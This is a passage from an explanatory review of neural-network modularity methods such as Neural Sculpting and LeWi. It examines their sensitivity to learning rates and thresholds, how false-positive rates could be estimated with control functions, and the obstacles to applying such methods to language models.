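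The benefit of choosing the best learning rate and batch size depends on the function. For the function with input-separable sub-functions, every usable combination succeeded for all four seeds, so choosing the best one did not raise the success rate. The function with a reused sub-function was much more sensitive to these settings. The next table shows its published success rates, averaged over the usable batch sizes, for networks with two or three hidden layers of 24 units.

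| Learning rate | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 |

The average success rate across all 31 usable combinations is 0.52, while the main experiment succeeded in 35 of 36 trials on the same function. The two rates are not exactly comparable, because the tuning trials had to match the whole hierarchy, while the main experiment required only a matching module and included other widths and shallower networks. Still, someone who picked a combination at random could expect a much lower success rate than the published one.

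On an unfamiliar task, nobody can choose the learning rate by counting correct recoveries. Since low learning rates leave too many units and links in place, one could instead pick the rate that gives the sparsest network with the required accuracy. This rule is sensible and needs no function graph, but Patil and colleagues did not test whether it selects the settings that recover the right parts.

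The clustering thresholds raise a similar problem. For images, Patil and colleagues changed the threshold for the distance score M from −0.2 to −0.3 and the threshold for joining clusters from 90 to 60 per cent. A layer with a lowest M of −0.25 could therefore keep its clusters under one M threshold and lose them under the other.

The researchers did not explain how they chose the thresholds for images. Some change between kinds of data is reasonable, but a third kind might need a third pair of thresholds, and the method includes no procedure for finding them. Reporting the modules over a range of thresholds would help, because a division that persists from 0.6 to 0.9 is more credible than one that appears only at 0.6.

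The later Boolean tests partly address these problems because they used new functions, but it is safer to settle the whole procedure beforehand, as Zhou and colleagues did.

### How often would the method report parts that are not there?

A method's false-positive rate is how often it reports several modules for a function that has no separate parts. Patil and colleagues' only evidence on this rate comes from one control function, on which all 36 trials succeeded.

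Estimating the false-positive rate would require many different control functions. If a researcher tested 36 of them once each and got no false alarms, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate would run from 0 to 10 per cent. Lowering the upper limit to 1 per cent would take about 370 functions with no false alarms.

The difference between 10 and 1 per cent can matter more than the recovery rate. Suppose a method finds modules in 97 per cent of the tasks that have parts:

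| Tasks that have parts | False-positive rate | Positive reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 52% |
| 10% | 1% | 92% |

Nobody knows what share of natural tasks have parts that such a method could find. If the share is small, half of the reported divisions could be wrong even when the method has an excellent recovery rate on known functions.

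Picking control functions by intuition is risky, as the pixel-counting task showed, but random truth tables can easily supply hundreds of them because they almost never divide into parts. Consider functions of eight bits in which four of the inputs affect the answer only through a single intermediate bit. For a given choice of four inputs, at most 2⁴⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible functions have this form. Even counting all 70 ways to choose the four inputs, fewer than one random function in 10⁶⁰ has this kind of part.

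A demanding control is hard to design, because a random function may need so many links that pruning hardly thins the network, and the method returns a single module for any dense network. A fair control should be about as sparse as the networks that do have modules. One way to get this is to randomly rearrange the links within each layer of each successfully pruned network, then run only the clustering step. This would test the clustering but not the pruning, which could also create false modules, so controls trained on random functions are needed too.

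There is some reason to expect false alarms, because the separability test treats two units as separate if they share even slightly fewer later units than expected. If two units each reach five of ten later units at random, the expected overlap is 2.5. In Patil and colleagues' binomial model, the overlap is 2 or less about 53 per cent of the time, so the test alone would separate such units about that often. The full method probably has a lower false-positive rate, because it runs the test only in certain cases and a second check can overrule the result.

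Modules can also match known intermediate values by chance. Under Zhou and colleagues' matching rule, about one random group in 20 would match any given value. With 20 modules and seven intermediate values, there are 140 possible pairs, so about seven would match by chance if the modules were no better than random groups. Their comparison with untrained and randomized networks is therefore important, because the modules in those networks go through the same matching procedure and chance matches raise their scores too.

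### From small networks to language models

*Neural Sculpting* would be hard to apply to a language model even if its recovery rates carried over. Pruning needs a clear accuracy target, which for a truth table is 100 per cent. A language model gives probabilities for the next word, and removing almost any link changes them slightly. A researcher would have to decide how much extra loss to accept, and the modules it finds could depend on that decision.

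Retraining time is another obstacle. Removing 40 per cent of the original links in steps of 0.5 per cent takes at least 80 rounds of retraining, each as long as the original training, though larger steps would reduce the number of rounds. Patil and colleagues list transformers as a subject for future work.

A test's settings may not carry over even between small networks. Zhou and colleagues calibrated their test of replaced activity on networks with four hidden layers of 32 units, using examples with planted solutions. They did not apply it to their networks with eight hidden layers of 64 units, because the calibration did not cover them. Language models are far larger and perform many tasks at once, whereas each of Gupta and colleagues' transformers has a single circuit. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled networks "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

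Researchers have nevertheless found specialized groups of units in language models. Zhou and colleagues cite two examples, *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) and *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (2024). The 2026 clustering studies by Yu, Shilov, Arora and their colleagues also found groups, based on activity and on estimated effects. These findings make it plausible that large networks have some modular organization, but they do not show that the groups match the parts of a task, because nobody has a function graph for predicting text.

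Circuits worked out by hand are one substitute for the graph, but they can be wrong. Lindner and colleagues cite induction heads, which are attention heads that researchers had used to explain how transformers learn from earlier text. Later work found that this explanation needed changes even for small transformers made only of attention heads. If a clustering method's result doesn't match such a circuit, either one could be wrong.

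Removal tests with shuffled groups are a better substitute because they can be used to estimate false positives. Chance could account for roughly three in ten of the texts on which a group passed in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, judging by the shuffled groups. There is no matching estimate of what the method missed. On the texts where no group passed, the model may have had no separate group for the prediction, or the method may have failed to find it.

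Prediction error can also be used in place of a graph. Zhou and colleagues trained LeWi, their method with movable units, to predict how simulated robots and other physical systems would move. It had a lower error than a dense network on 16 of 17 tasks and outperformed seven other methods in 99 of 119 comparisons. The gains were less consistent for bodies with many joints and for robots handling objects, where many variables affect each other. This pattern fits the idea that LeWi benefits from tasks with sparse interactions, but a lower error does not identify the parts of any of these tasks.
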